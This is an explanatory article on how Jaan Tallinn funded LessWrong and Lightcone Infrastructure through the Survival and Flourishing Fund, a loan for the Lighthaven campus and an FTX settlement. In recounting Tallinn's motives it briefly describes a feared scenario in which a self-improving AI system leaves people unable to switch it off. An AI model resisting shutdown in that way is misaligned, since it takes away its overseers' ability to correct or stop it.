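# Jaan Tallinn's funding of LessWrong and Lightcone Infrastructure

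## Who Tallinn and Lightcone are, and how the fund sets a grant

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer and philanthropist who made a fortune as a co-founder of the internet-calling company Skype. Since 2019 he has funded a good deal of the work behind LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and artificial intelligence, and Lightcone Infrastructure, the Berkeley nonprofit that runs it. Most of the publicly recorded money came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which asks a changing group of evaluators to score applicants and then converts the scores into grant amounts. Tallinn's giving centres on the danger that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. That worry also led him to co-found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, which do research and advocacy.

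LessWrong began in 2009 around the essays of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A small team led by Oliver Habryka rebuilt the site, relaunched it in 2017, and then built the AI Alignment Forum, a sister site for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The team later took the name Lightcone Infrastructure and now also runs Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley.

For years Lightcone's fiscal sponsor was the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches workshops on reasoning. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that legally receives money on behalf of a project that is not itself a charity. In SFF's grant list, CFAR is the receiving charity for every LessWrong and Lightcone grant from 2019 to 2023. Lightcone Infrastructure Inc. first appears there under its own name in the main 2024 round.

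SFF grew out of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports researchers working on threats to human survival. BERI had been passing Tallinn's donations on to other charities and wanted to stop. It announced that Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had been central to those grants, would oversee the hand-off. In 2019 BERI gave the new fund about $2 million, which had come from Tallinn. Critch, who set up the fund, had also co-founded BERI and, before that, CFAR, the charity that received LessWrong's money. Overlaps like this make the conflict-of-interest rules below more important than they would be at a large foundation.

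SFF describes itself as a "virtual fund". It collects applications, runs the evaluation and tells donors what the evaluators would support. The donors then decide what to fund and pay for it. SFF also has one charitable account of its own, a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. By 2025, the recommendations from a single round totaled $34.33 million, all of it Tallinn's money.

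### The S-Process

The fund calls its method the S-Process, where the S stands for "simulation". Tallinn starts a round by inviting people he would like as evaluators, whom SFF calls Recommenders. In the late-2021 round, he picked the final group partly by rules of thumb (a range of views, a mix of new and returning evaluators) and partly at random. Six Recommenders served in the second half of 2023. Twelve served in 2025, three of them anonymously.

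The Recommenders read the list of applicants and declare their conflicts of interest. In the 2021 round, the group voted on each conflict. Someone with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but could not direct money to it. This rule has a limited effect on who gets funded, because any one of the other Recommenders can still fund the same applicant.

Each Recommender then draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good the next dollar would do given how much the applicant has already received. In 2021, three numbers defined the curve: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bends in between. The simplest curve is a straight line. If the first dollar is worth v and the useful maximum is M, then after x dollars the next one is worth v × (1 − x/M).

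This has the drawback of rewarding large requests. If an applicant's useful maximum is $1 million, the next dollar still counts as half as valuable as the first after it has received $500,000. If the maximum is $100,000, the value halves by $50,000 and reaches zero at $100,000. Two groups doing equally good work can get very different grants because one has a credible plan for spending more. Recommenders can partly compensate by bending the curve.

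An algorithm allocates the money, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explained when it announced that year's second round. The Recommenders take turns, and on each turn the software uses one Recommender's curves to put money where that person rates the next dollar highest. It takes into account what the others have already allocated, so a Recommender's favourite may be fully funded before that Recommender's own budget runs low. In 2021, the algorithm allocated $1,000 at a time.

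After the first run of the simulation, the Recommenders meet, vote on which applicants are most worth discussing, argue, change their curves and run it again. Their numbers become final at the end of the last meeting.

Tallinn has his own curves, which show how valuable he thinks it is to let each Recommender direct the next dollar. In the 2021 round, the Recommender who directed the most money had about twice as much as the one who directed the least. After the Recommenders direct their shares, the donor can still make final adjustments to individual grants, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

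### An invented example

Suppose two Recommenders, Ana and Ben, have $300,000 to allocate between a journal, a school and a clinic. (All of this is made up.) Tallinn trusts them equally, so each directs $150,000, and to keep the arithmetic short they spend it in slices of $50,000. These are the values they put on each successive slice:

| Recommender and applicant | First $50,000 | Second $50,000 | Third $50,000 |
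| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana, journal | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Ana, school | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Ana, clinic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, journal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, school | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Ben, clinic | 9 | 7 | 4 |

Ana goes first and funds the journal (10). Ben funds the clinic (9). Ana funds the journal again (9), and Ben the clinic (7). On her last turn, Ana funds the journal (7) because she still prefers it to the school (6). Ben's value for the clinic has dropped to 4, so he funds the school (6). The journal gets $150,000, the clinic $100,000 and the school $50,000.

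If the two Recommenders had averaged their scores and bought the six best slices, the school would have moved from last place to first with the same scores. The school's slices average 6, 5 and 4; the journal's average 5, 4.5 and 3.5; the clinic's average 4.5, 3.5 and 2. The school would have received $150,000, the journal $100,000 and the clinic $50,000.

The result also depends on how much Tallinn trusts Ana and Ben. If he lets Ben direct $200,000 and Ana only $100,000, Ana loses her third turn and Ben gains a fourth. Ben spends it on the school, which he rates 5 at that point, against 4 for the clinic. All three applicants then get $100,000. Tallinn has moved $50,000 from the journal to the school without needing an opinion on either.

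### What a grant says about Tallinn's own view

The tilt towards strong individual support is intentional. SFF's announcements note that the method favours applicants that at least one Recommender is excited about, and that the results do not represent the group's average opinion. Recommenders can publicly disown a recommendation, but this doesn't necessarily stop the grant. In 2025 at least two disowned the recommendation for a company called Ovelle Bio, which still received $667,000.

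That year SFF partly offset this by adding a simulated "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which allocates money according to the average of everyone's curves. It distributed $3.58 million, roughly a tenth of the round. The research group FAR AI got $676,000 of its $919,000 from the simulated average, which suggests broad approval. AI Safety Camp, a training programme, got all of its $200,000 from the three Recommenders on one of the round's specialised tracks.

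So an S-Process grant to Lightcone suggests that at least one person whom Tallinn trusted with a budget rated Lightcone highly, and that Tallinn let the figure stand. This is some evidence about what he thinks, because he chooses the pool of Recommenders, sets how much each can direct, and publishes priorities that guide them, though they are free to depart from these. But it is weaker evidence than a gift he decides on alone. In 2023, for example, he gave $1,000,000 to the physicist Max Tegmark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before the round had finished, and the S-Process figure for the same group turned out to be $223,000.

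### How to read the public list

SFF's website lists its grants by round, with the source of the money, the organisation, the amount, the receiving charity and the purpose. This list is the best record of Tallinn's support for Lightcone, though it is easy to misread.

The listed amounts are recommendations. Most presumably turn into payments, but SFF warns that some may fall through if the donor finds them too difficult or slow to finalise, and that details can change after publication. In the source column, "SFF DAF", which appears in the early rounds, means the fund's own donor-advised account, which Tallinn's donations filled. A total for Tallinn should leave out other donors' money, but the list doesn't always separate it. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb has his own rows in the early rounds, but some later rows name two donors together and give their sums in the same order.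 For example, the row for the research project AI Impacts in the second half of 2023 lists "$162,000 and $179,000". The first sum came from the Future of Life Institute and the second from Tallinn. Many rows for 2026, including Lightcone's, also combine two donors.

**Speculation Grants** are quick grants that individuals called Speculators can approve before a round finishes. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) wrote in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* that he was given $200,000 of Tallinn's money to give to charities more or less as he chose. By February 2025, about 40 Speculators had a combined budget of roughly $20 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, and Tallinn supplied all of it.

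A Speculation Grant is normally an advance. If an applicant has received Y dollars early and the round's recommendation is then Z, the further payment is max(0, Z − Y), so the applicant ends up with whichever is larger. Lightcone's $410,000 from the second half of 2023 includes a $250,000 Speculation Grant, which left $160,000 to be paid. Adding the published figures of $410,000 and $250,000 would count the $250,000 twice.

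The programme also gives Speculators a reason to anticipate the Recommenders' valuations. After each round, SFF refills a Speculator's budget according to how highly the Recommenders value the grants that person made. In the fund's example, a Speculator with $200,000 makes a $50,000 grant, leaving $150,000. Under the Recommenders' curves, the grant is worth $33,000, measured against the best dollar in the round. Tallinn's chosen refill rate triples that to $99,000, which brings the Speculator's budget to $249,000. Applicants now need a Speculation Grant to be sure of consideration in the main round, so Speculators also act as gatekeepers. Habryka is a Speculator, and he and Critch designed the programme's process and software.

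The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) introduced **Matching Pledges** in 2025 and marks them with ‡. Recipients get the money only if they raise outside donations by a deadline, and donations from Tallinn or organizations he funds don't count. Applicants choose their own rate, from $0.25 to $4 of Tallinn's money per outside dollar. SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* gives the example of an applicant that wants its first $35,000 outright and hopes to have $50,000 of donations matched at two to one. If it is recommended for $100,000, it gets $35,000 as an ordinary grant and a pledge of $65,000, and it has to raise $32,500 to claim the whole pledge.

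Asking for a pledge also raises an applicant's recommendation. The software estimates the value the applicant would get from Tallinn's money plus the donations it is likely to attract, divides this by the value of Tallinn's money alone, and multiplies every Recommender's curve for that applicant by the result. A total that includes pledges is not directly comparable with one from before 2025, because part of it depends on other donors and the condition itself helped increase it. The pledges aren't legally binding.

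**Initiative Committee grants** skip the S-Process. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says the committee consists of Tallinn, Critch, another adviser named Eric Rogstad, and two to five anonymous voters who approve or reject each grant. It takes no applications and approaches recipients itself. Tallinn helps discuss each grant, so these grants are better evidence of his own judgement than S-Process figures are, but because the votes are anonymous, the decisions can't be clearly attributed to him alone. Lightcone received two such grants in 2024, both through CFAR.

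A charity may receive a grant only to pass it on to another project. In early 2021, CFAR received $1,207,000 for its own work and a separate grant on behalf of LessWrong. Counting all of that money as LessWrong funding would badly overstate Tallinn's support for the forum.

Since becoming a receiving charity itself, Lightcone has also received grants on behalf of others. In the 2025 round it was the receiving charity for AI Lab Watch, which tracks AI companies' safety practices; a project called Missing Measures; and the researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell. Those four recommendations add up to $1,197,000, nearly as much as Lightcone's own recommendation that year, including pledges. Adding up grants by the organisation column, rather than by receiving charity, keeps this money out of Lightcone's own total.

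## The first grants to LessWrong and the reasons for them, 2019 to 2021

LessWrong first appears in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) grant list in the third quarter of 2019, with $260,000 for "LessWrong 2.0", the team's name for the relaunched site. The team received grants in three more rounds by the end of 2021. The figures below come from SFF, and the last column shows the team's share of all the grant money listed for that round.

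| Round | Tallinn | SFF DAF | Other donors | Total | Share of round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019, third quarter | – | $260,000 | – | $260,000 | 30% |
| 2020, first half | $110,000 | $290,000 | $30,000 (Jed McCaleb) | $430,000 | 24% |
| 2021, first half | $1,055,000 | – | – | $1,055,000 | 11% |
| 2021, second half | $380,000 | – | $500,000 (Casey and Family Foundation) | $880,000 | 9% |
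| All four | $1,545,000 | $550,000 | $530,000 | $2,625,000 | |

Including the SFF DAF, about $2.1 million of the $2.6 million was originally Tallinn's.

The team's yearly funding grew about sevenfold between 2019 and 2021, while its share of each round shrank. LessWrong received more than any other applicant in early 2020, but by late 2021 Lightcone ranked fifth by amount received. The larger grants therefore probably reflect growth in the total money available more than a growing preference for LessWrong.

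The pool of grant money grew largely because Tallinn was giving more. In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (Tallinn, 2020), he publicly committed to giving a minimum amount each year from 2020 to 2024, set at 20,000 times that year's lowest price of the cryptocurrency ether. *Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2021) put his grants for 2020 at $4.3 million, about twice the minimum. *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2022) reported $22 million for 2021, against a minimum of $14.4 million.

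The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists no grant to LessWrong in its rounds for the last quarter of 2019 and the second half of 2020. *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) lists Habryka and Eric Rogstad as Recommenders in the second of those rounds. SFF lists only successful applicants, so LessWrong may simply not have applied.

The Casey and Family Foundation's $500,000 grant to Lightcone was its only grant in the late-2021 round. It's unclear whether this money covered part of the amount the Recommenders had already chosen for Lightcone or was added to it. If it covered part, the Recommenders wanted Lightcone to receive $880,000, not just the $380,000 that came from Tallinn.

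Some of Tallinn's money may have reached the team before 2019. The AI Alignment Forum launched on 29 October 2018 after a beta that began in July, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry. At the launch, its developers thanked BERI, Rogstad and several others for their support. Tallinn was already working with BERI on his giving, but the developers gave no sums and didn't say whose money BERI had used.

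### Tallinn's own reasons

In *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, Tallinn told Nathan Labenz that his concern about AI came from the idea of recursive self-improvement. An AI system that can improve its own design might get better at improving itself further, and people might then lose the ability to switch it off. Tallinn credited the idea to the mathematician I.J. Good, who published it in 1965, but he came across it on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog where Yudkowsky wrote before LessWrong existed. He found Yudkowsky's version very clear, and in 2018 he still thought it described one way things could go badly wrong.

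He then examined the arguments of people at Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Tallinn compared this to debugging. He looks for an error in an argument, and if he can't find one, he gives the conclusion some probability. By 2018 this had left him with several competing scenarios. In one, AI systems become better planners than humans but don't understand their own workings well enough to improve themselves suddenly.

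In the interview, Tallinn didn't present this as a reason to fund LessWrong, though a public forum is a good place to find errors in arguments. When Labenz asked where a donor could get the best value in AI safety, Tallinn named BERI and recommended the advice of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. He also mentioned funding a project in Berkeley that was trying to reconcile different hypotheses about AI, but he didn't name it, and nothing else he said links it to LessWrong.

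Tallinn said he gave seed money to people who seemed smart and shared his aims, and gave more if they stuck around and became productive. Over roughly a decade he had supported between 10 and 20 organisations and projects. Almost all were nonprofits, because he thought an organisation pursuing both profit and the good of the world would have to compromise on one. In 2017 he decided to scale up his giving, explaining half-jokingly that the human economy might not survive human-level AI, in which case there was no point in still having a fortune when it arrived.

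LessWrong's grants fit the pattern of seed money followed by larger sums. But this is weak evidence that Tallinn was applying his own rule, because the Recommenders' valuations largely determined the amounts.

Tallinn's later comments are mostly short replies to readers. In 2021 he ranked extending human life below "civilisation's life extension", his term for reducing existential risk, though he was happy to support both. The following year a reader who had seen his philanthropy page described him as a fan of funding altruistic software projects and asked about open source. Tallinn replied that possible negative side effects could spoil the expected value of nearly all longtermist projects (those aimed at the far future), because their intended benefits are often several causal steps away. This is the closest any of these exchanges comes to LessWrong, which is itself software. His reasoning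 also applies to forums, though he wasn't discussing them.

Geography also mattered, because LessWrong's team was in Berkeley, in the San Francisco Bay Area. Tallinn (2025) wrote in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* that so much of his money goes to the United States because of where he found his collaborators. When he became interested in AI safety, he said, almost everyone who knew anything about it was in the Bay Area, with a few more in Oxford.

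None of these statements gives a reason for funding LessWrong itself. Tallinn does post his yearly giving reports on the site, and he contributed comments to the final exchange between Shah and Yudkowsky in a series of AI alignment discussions that MIRI organised in late 2021. He presumably finds this sort of public argument worthwhile, but that doesn't show how much money he thinks it deserves.

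### The evaluators in late 2021

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who often writes on LessWrong, was a Recommender, one of the evaluators, in the round in which Lightcone got $880,000. His round allocated $9.6 million, which matches the $9,609,000 total of SFF's grants for the second half of 2021, and those grants include the recipients he discussed.

The same round had six Recommenders: Mowshowitz, Habryka, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes, and three who stayed anonymous. Habryka could not fund his own organisation. The group also excluded Mowshowitz from funding it, as he wrote for the site and was a close friend of Raymond Arnold, one of its developers. On reflection Mowshowitz agreed with the decision, although he thought it had cost Lightcone a decent amount of money. At most four Recommenders could therefore fund Lightcone, and Mowshowitz's reasons do not explain the $880,000.

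Mowshowitz valued LessWrong highly and suspected that it was getting too little investment, but he didn't think an extra grant would go towards the forum. He thought a better LessWrong needed the right people to work on it, and money couldn't easily produce them. He was excited instead by Lightcone's newer plan to give people working on AI safety a well-equipped office, free meals and staff to run errands.

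He argued that only a few people do this work and that they lose a surprising amount of time to small chores. He had repeatedly seen projects stall and communities fall apart over problems that modest spending could have solved. He also saw risks, such as choosing badly who gets access or attracting people who mainly want the perks. The plan would also benefit people like him. Elsewhere in his discussion of the round, he urged deep scepticism of the conclusion that giving more money or power to people like oneself would do the most good, and only slightly less scepticism when the conclusion is to build a community of such people. Lightcone's plan comes close to the latter, and he admitted that he probably shouldn't be the one deciding on it.

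If the other Recommenders saw the grant as he did, most of the $880,000 was meant to support offices and services. In that case, the three earlier rounds, which totaled $1,745,000, are clearer evidence of support for the forum.

Mowshowitz praised his fellow Recommenders for acting in good faith but had serious complaints about the process, including that the round had too much money for the applicants it attracted. He thought any Recommender in sole charge of the $9.6 million would have returned a substantial part of it. Applicants were therefore judged more on a pass-or-fail basis than by rank, and one could get a large grant without any Recommender being especially enthusiastic. This makes a grant from this round weaker evidence of strong support than one from a crowded round. By contrast, Tallinn described SFF's funds as "ridiculously contested" in 2025.

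Mowshowitz also thought insiders had an advantage. The Recommenders had little time and relied heavily on reputations and existing impressions, and some applicants got six- or seven-figure grants after very little investigation. SFF has no formal connection to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, but most of the money went to groups that openly identified with it. He counted Lightcone among those groups. Being well known in this circle probably helped Lightcone, but it also led to the conflicts of interest that kept at least one willing Recommender from funding it.

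A third complaint was that the software treated "not that great" and "actively terrible" almost the same, so one enthusiast could fund a project that everyone else considered harmful. Recommenders sometimes tried to talk each other out of such grants. At the start of the round, any Recommender could also keep a grant off the public list, although the applicant would still get the money. The six unanimously gave up this power, partly because not using it against a grant would have looked like endorsing that grant. If the same rule applied in earlier rounds, SFF's list for those years may be missing some grants.

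Mowshowitz suggested letting Recommenders enter negative values, funding broadly supported applicants before dividing up the rest, and paying researchers to investigate applicants in advance. The simulated average that SFF added in 2025 resembles the second idea.

### Whether the forums helped research

Supporting a forum makes sense as a way to reduce AI risk only if the forum improves the research or attracts people who will. The AI Alignment Forum was meant to do both. At launch it had between 50 and 100 members, mostly researchers at organizations such as MIRI, DeepMind and OpenAI. Only members could post there directly, which let specialists talk among themselves. The software copied everything they wrote there to LessWrong, where anyone could comment. Members could also promote good contributions from LessWrong to the smaller site, which gave newcomers a way to get noticed.

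Lightcone claims that this made a big difference. It says that in 2017 a newcomer could hardly learn enough from public writing to contribute to the field, or would have needed more than 200 hours, but that by 2020 many people could do so after 20 to 30 hours with the best material on LessWrong. In support, it quotes Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, who wrote in 2020 that the Alignment Forum had improved the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10".

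Shah knew the material well, and 3 out of 10 is not a flattering score. But he had helped make what he was rating, since his series *Value Learning* was one of those the forum launched with. The rating is also one person's impression on a scale he didn't define, and Lightcone chose to quote it in an appeal for donations. Even if the rating is accurate, it describes how easy the field was to learn, and better teaching materials don't necessarily lead to better research.

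Some of the other testimony is more specific, and is better evidence than a score because it describes what people did differently. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, said that Alex Zhu's 2018 explanation of Paul Christiano's research programme helped him understand the programme as a whole and was a major factor in his decision to work on it. Rob Bensinger of MIRI recalled in 2021 that LessWrong had made him more comfortable publishing dialogues that MIRI had previously kept private.

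Neither can show what would have happened without the forums. Researchers had other places to publish in 2018, including Christiano's own blog and an older forum for mathematical work on AI agents, and some of the same writing would probably have appeared there. Lightcone's best reply is that Christiano put *What Failure Looks Like*, one of his most influential essays, only on the Alignment Forum even though he had that blog. He clearly preferred the forum's audience, at least for that essay, but he might have written it anyway.

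Surveys avoid some of these problems because someone other than Lightcone chose the respondents and asked about competing projects. In 2020 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy asked people it thought were doing good work in its priority areas what had helped them get involved or become more effective. It weighted the answers by the impact it expected each person to have and compared the results with each project's cost. LessWrong cost $46 per point of impact, against $88 for 80,000 Hours and $273 for CFAR. Only SPARC did better, at $9, but it was run largely by volunteers and the figure left out the value of their time.

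In a second survey, in 2023, Open Philanthropy counted how often respondents named each project among the most important. About 40 named LessWrong, excluding Yudkowsky's writing, and about 15 named Lightcone's other work. 80,000 Hours got about 125 mentions but had a much larger budget. Lightcone divided the mentions by estimated spending and got 6.8 per million dollars for itself and 6.4 for 80,000 Hours, but warned that this was an abuse of the numbers. Open Philanthropy had rounded its counts to the nearest five, and the rounding error alone could be larger than Lightcone's lead.

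Both surveys are decent evidence that LessWrong helped people who went on to work on AI safety, and did so cheaply. They leave out anyone who read the site and lost interest, or who went on to do something harmful. Habryka wrote in 2024 that the negative effects of the wider social circle around LessWrong were probably comparable in size to the positive ones, and that he wasn't sure which were larger. He also thought Lightcone had reduced the harm considerably, but the surveys can't test that because they covered only what had helped.

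## The Lighthaven loan and the largest grants, 2022 to 2024

The offices that appealed to Mowshowitz in 2021 were the start of Lightcone's expansion into physical spaces. The team had been asking LessWrong's users what held back their work, and more and more of them mentioned finding collaborators and getting detailed feedback. New website features couldn't do much about either problem. As the pandemic lockdowns ended, Lightcone opened a shared office in downtown Berkeley. In November 2022 it bought a Berkeley hotel, the Rose Garden Inn, for $16.5 million and renovated it to make Lighthaven.

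Habryka (2024), in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, explained how the Lighthaven hotel was supposed to help LessWrong. He thinks new readers who end up contributing ideas to LessWrong usually take three or four years to do so, and spend much of that time talking to people in person. Lighthaven hosts conferences and fellowships where they can do this, and Lightcone filled it with nooks that keep most conversations to between two and six people. The plan is for this to improve the writing on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and in late 2024 Habryka thought it would take another two or three years to find out whether it had worked.

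### The loan

Tallinn financed the purchase with a loan. A Lightcone staff member wrote in the EA Forum thread *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* that a single transaction covered the $16.5 million purchase and $3.3 million for construction. Lightcone has since rounded the $19.8 million total to $20 million. The interest is about $1 million a year, or 5%.

Tallinn probably made the loan through a company, Slimrock Investments Pte. Ltd., although Lightcone's own statements name only him. An unanswered forum question, *Who is Slimrock Investments Pte. Ltd*, reports that Alameda County's records of the purchase name Slimrock, a holding company in Singapore, under an "assignment of rents", which gives a lender a claim on a property's income if the borrower stops paying. Lightcone never received the purchase money directly, and the staff member wasn't sure how the finances worked.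 The hotel itself also seems to be security for the debt, since the staff member described Lightcone as owing Tallinn either about $16 million or a hotel.

Adding the $20 million loan to Tallinn's grants would make his giving look several times larger than it was. The loan gave Lightcone a hotel and a building budget, but also a debt of the same size, so at first Lightcone was no richer. It then owes its lender about $1 million in interest each year. In a year when Tallinn gives Lightcone $1 million and Lightcone pays the full interest, the two payments cancel out.

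The loan may still have contained a gift, if Tallinn charged less than a bank would have. If the market rate were 8%, for example, borrowing at 5% would save Lightcone $600,000 a year. The real saving depends on what a bank would have charged, if any bank would have lent at all. Two years later, Lightcone was struggling to borrow against a neighbouring building worth about $1 million, which it owned outright, because banks considered it an unusual borrower.

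Tallinn also took a risk that a bank might have refused. Habryka guessed that Lighthaven would sell for about $15 million to a buyer who wanted an ordinary hotel, though he thought $20 million was reasonable for a working conference venue. At the lower price, Tallinn would lose about $5 million if Lightcone defaulted and he had to sell.

The renovation cost $7 million to $8 million by one of Lightcone's later estimates, partly because the builders found far more water damage and mould than Lightcone had expected. The loan paid for a little under half of this, and most of the rest came from SFF and Open Philanthropy grants. So some of the money Tallinn gave outright also went into the building.

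Lighthaven earned more than Lightcone had planned for, but not enough to cover the interest. In 2024 it took in about $1.8 million and cost $1.6 million to staff, maintain and improve. The $1 million of interest turned that $200,000 surplus into an $800,000 loss. Lightcone was also short of cash, and it negotiated to move the interest payment due in early November 2024 to March 2025. It then had two interest payments due within twelve months, and Habryka warned that missing them would leave Lightcone close to bankruptcy. The two payments made up $2 million of the $3 million Lightcone was trying to raise, so members of the public who donated were helping to pay its debt to Tallinn.

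### The grants

Tallinn gave Lightcone nearly $5.4 million in grants for general support from 2022 to 2024, about two and a half times what he had provided from 2019 to 2021. The sums below are from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and all the money was Tallinn's.

| Round | General support | Share of round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022, second half | $1,000,000 | 11% |
| 2023, first half | $1,733,000 | 9% |
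| 2023, second half | $410,000 | 4% |
| 2024, Initiative Committee | $1,720,000 | 10% |
| 2024, main round | $513,500 | 3% |
| Total | $5,376,500 | |

Lightcone received the second-largest grant in late 2022 and the third-largest in early 2023. After that its S-Process grants fell sharply, even though the main 2024 round was about as large as the one in early 2023. SFF lists no grants to Lightcone in the first half of 2022, when Lightcone had begun to receive money from another donor, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

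Lightcone received much of the money from the later grants early, as Speculation Grants, which made up more than half of the late-2023 grant and $420,000 of the $513,500 in 2024. It needed the money quickly, as it had only about $200,000 in the bank when it appealed to the public at the end of 2024.

The 2024 round had twelve Recommenders, divided between a main track and two smaller ones on fairness and freedom. The main track recommended $439,000 for Lightcone, the freedom track $28,000 and the fairness track nothing, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Another $47,000 came from the simulated average of all the Recommenders. This average supplied 9% of both Lightcone's total and the whole round, so Lightcone's support was about as broad as a typical recipient's.

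The Initiative Committee also gave Lightcone $200,000 in 2024 to work on prototypes of flexible hardware-enabled governors, or "flexHEGs". These are controls built into AI chips to enforce limits on how people can use the chips. The table omits this grant because it has little to do with running a forum or a campus. It also omits money that Lightcone only passed on, such as $170,000 for the Macrostrategy Research Initiative in 2024.

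### The FTX claim

FTX had encouraged Lightcone to expand quickly. Its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, gave Lightcone about $4 million in 2022, mostly for the shared offices, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. FTX also covered a $1 million deposit for the hotel purchase, which it was due to get back once the sale went through. The sale closed on 4 November 2022, and FTX filed for bankruptcy a week later. Habryka has since said that Lighthaven would have made sense without FTX, but that nobody would have been willing to take the risk.

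FTX's bankruptcy estate, which collects money for the exchange's creditors, then sued in Delaware on 13 May 2024 to get the money back, according to PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). The defendants were CFAR, Lightcone, Lightcone Rose Garden LLC and FTX's own foundation. The estate relied on the law of fraudulent transfers, which lets it recover some payments made in the two years before a bankruptcy, such as money the bankrupt company gave away to cheat its creditors. A charity can lose such a case even if it did nothing wrong and spent the money exactly as the donor asked.

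Habryka put the claim at about $5 million. This included the $1 million deposit, which he said Lightcone had never owned and which was still with the company that handled the sale. Lightcone offered to settle for about $700,000, most of its cash and other assets, but the estate refused without a counter-offer. Lightcone had spent or committed nearly all of the grant money by the time FTX collapsed, and it was in the red until the third quarter of 2023.

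One reader on the EA Forum pointed out that the British and American arms of Effective Ventures, another charity group that had taken FTX money, paid the estate as much as they had received in 2022, and asked whether Lightcone had ignored the estate's attempts to contact it. Habryka said it had ignored some, because every lawyer he interviewed advised waiting, and that he now thought this was a mistake. Another reader argued that a charity gets some good out of a donation it has spent, while the customers FTX cheated get nothing. This is a fair reason to want a settlement even from a charity that acted in good faith.

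Lightcone said that by late 2024 it had settled for $1.7 million. Habryka called this about half of what Lightcone had received from FTX, but it was closer to 43% of the $4 million he had cited earlier. Legal fees came to a further 15%, or about $600,000.

Tallinn and SFF's parent organisation, Survival and Flourishing Corp. (SFC), provided the $1.7 million. They treated $1.29 million of it as an advance. Tallinn had settled on that as a fairer sum to recover than the full amount. He expects to pay only half of what later rounds recommend for Lightcone until the withheld halves add up to $1.29 million, which would take $2.58 million of recommendations.

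The Initiative Committee's $1,720,000 grant is very probably this money. The amount and year fit, SFC handles the committee's grants, and the recipient was CFAR, one of the organisations the estate had sued. SFF describes the grant only as general support, so the match is an inference. If it's right, nearly a third of the money in the table went to FTX's creditors and paid for no new work at Lightcone. Only about $430,000 of the grant would permanently add to Tallinn's giving, because he gets the rest back by paying less later.

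The settlement still greatly helped Lightcone, which could hardly have paid $1.7 million itself. As Lightcone's lender, Tallinn could also have lost money if a judgment had bankrupted it, but that may not have been why he helped.

### Open Philanthropy pulls back

In June 2023 Tallinn was Lightcone's second-biggest funder, after Open Philanthropy, according to *Lightcone Infrastructure/LessWrong is looking for funding* (Habryka, 2023). Open Philanthropy was already cutting back. That year it recommended two grants to Lightcone worth $2,960,000 over two years. Of this, $2,590,000 was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects. The other $370,000 was an "exit grant", a last payment to ease the end of its support for everything else Lightcone did. Open Philanthropy gave no reason for the exit when it described the grants.

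Lightcone later lost the support for LessWrong as well. Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. By Habryka's account, Good Ventures would no longer accept recommendations to fund Lightcone. He believed it was avoiding grants that might damage Moskovitz's reputation, and that this ruled out almost anything involving "rationality community building", even as a small part of an organisation's work. (Moskovitz did fund Lightcone in 2026, through SFF.)

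Habryka presented these losses as having little to do with the quality of Lightcone's work. He wrote that none of its past funders thought it had become less cost-effective, and that most of the Open Philanthropy staff who worked on AI safety still thought LessWrong well worth funding. This account of the funders' views is second-hand and comes from an appeal for donations. It's plausible for LessWrong, which Open Philanthropy was still funding in 2023. The exit grant makes it harder to believe about the offices and the campus, because Open Philanthropy had decided to stop funding them while still supporting the website.

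Other donors helped fill the gap in 2023. The cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Jed McCaleb and Vitalik Buterin gave $1 million each, and the blogger Scott Alexander gave $100,000. Lightcone still cut its annual spending from $8 million to $3 million. Tallinn's two recommendations that year came to $2,143,000, more than twice what either Buterin or McCaleb gave. They also exceeded Open Philanthropy's funding for the year, which was $1,480,000 if its $2,960,000 in grants is spread evenly over two years.

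By the end of 2024, Habryka estimated very roughly that Lightcone could count on only about a sixth of the funding it had in 2022. He treated FTX, Open Philanthropy and SFF as three equal funders, removed the first two, and halved SFF's share because of the settlement. He also complained that about half of SFF's Recommenders usually couldn't fund Lightcone because so many of them were friends of its staff. Lightcone therefore depended more on Tallinn while his S-Process grants to it were shrinking.

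### Building the funder's tools

Lightcone also works on the system used to decide its grants. It wrote the S-Process software with SFF, and by late 2024 the software had been used to distribute more than $100 million. Habryka's best guess was that the software had roughly doubled the good done by that money, and he was more confident of a gain of at least 20% to 30%. He gave no calculation for either figure, joking that the proof was too long for the margin.

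In 2023 Lightcone ran its own funding round, Lightspeed Grants, with Tallinn as the main funder. Habryka wanted to shorten applications, answer them faster, and stop donors from holding back in the hope that someone else would pay first. The round's initial budget was $5 million, but the recommended grants totaled $9.62 million, much of it for individuals and small projects.

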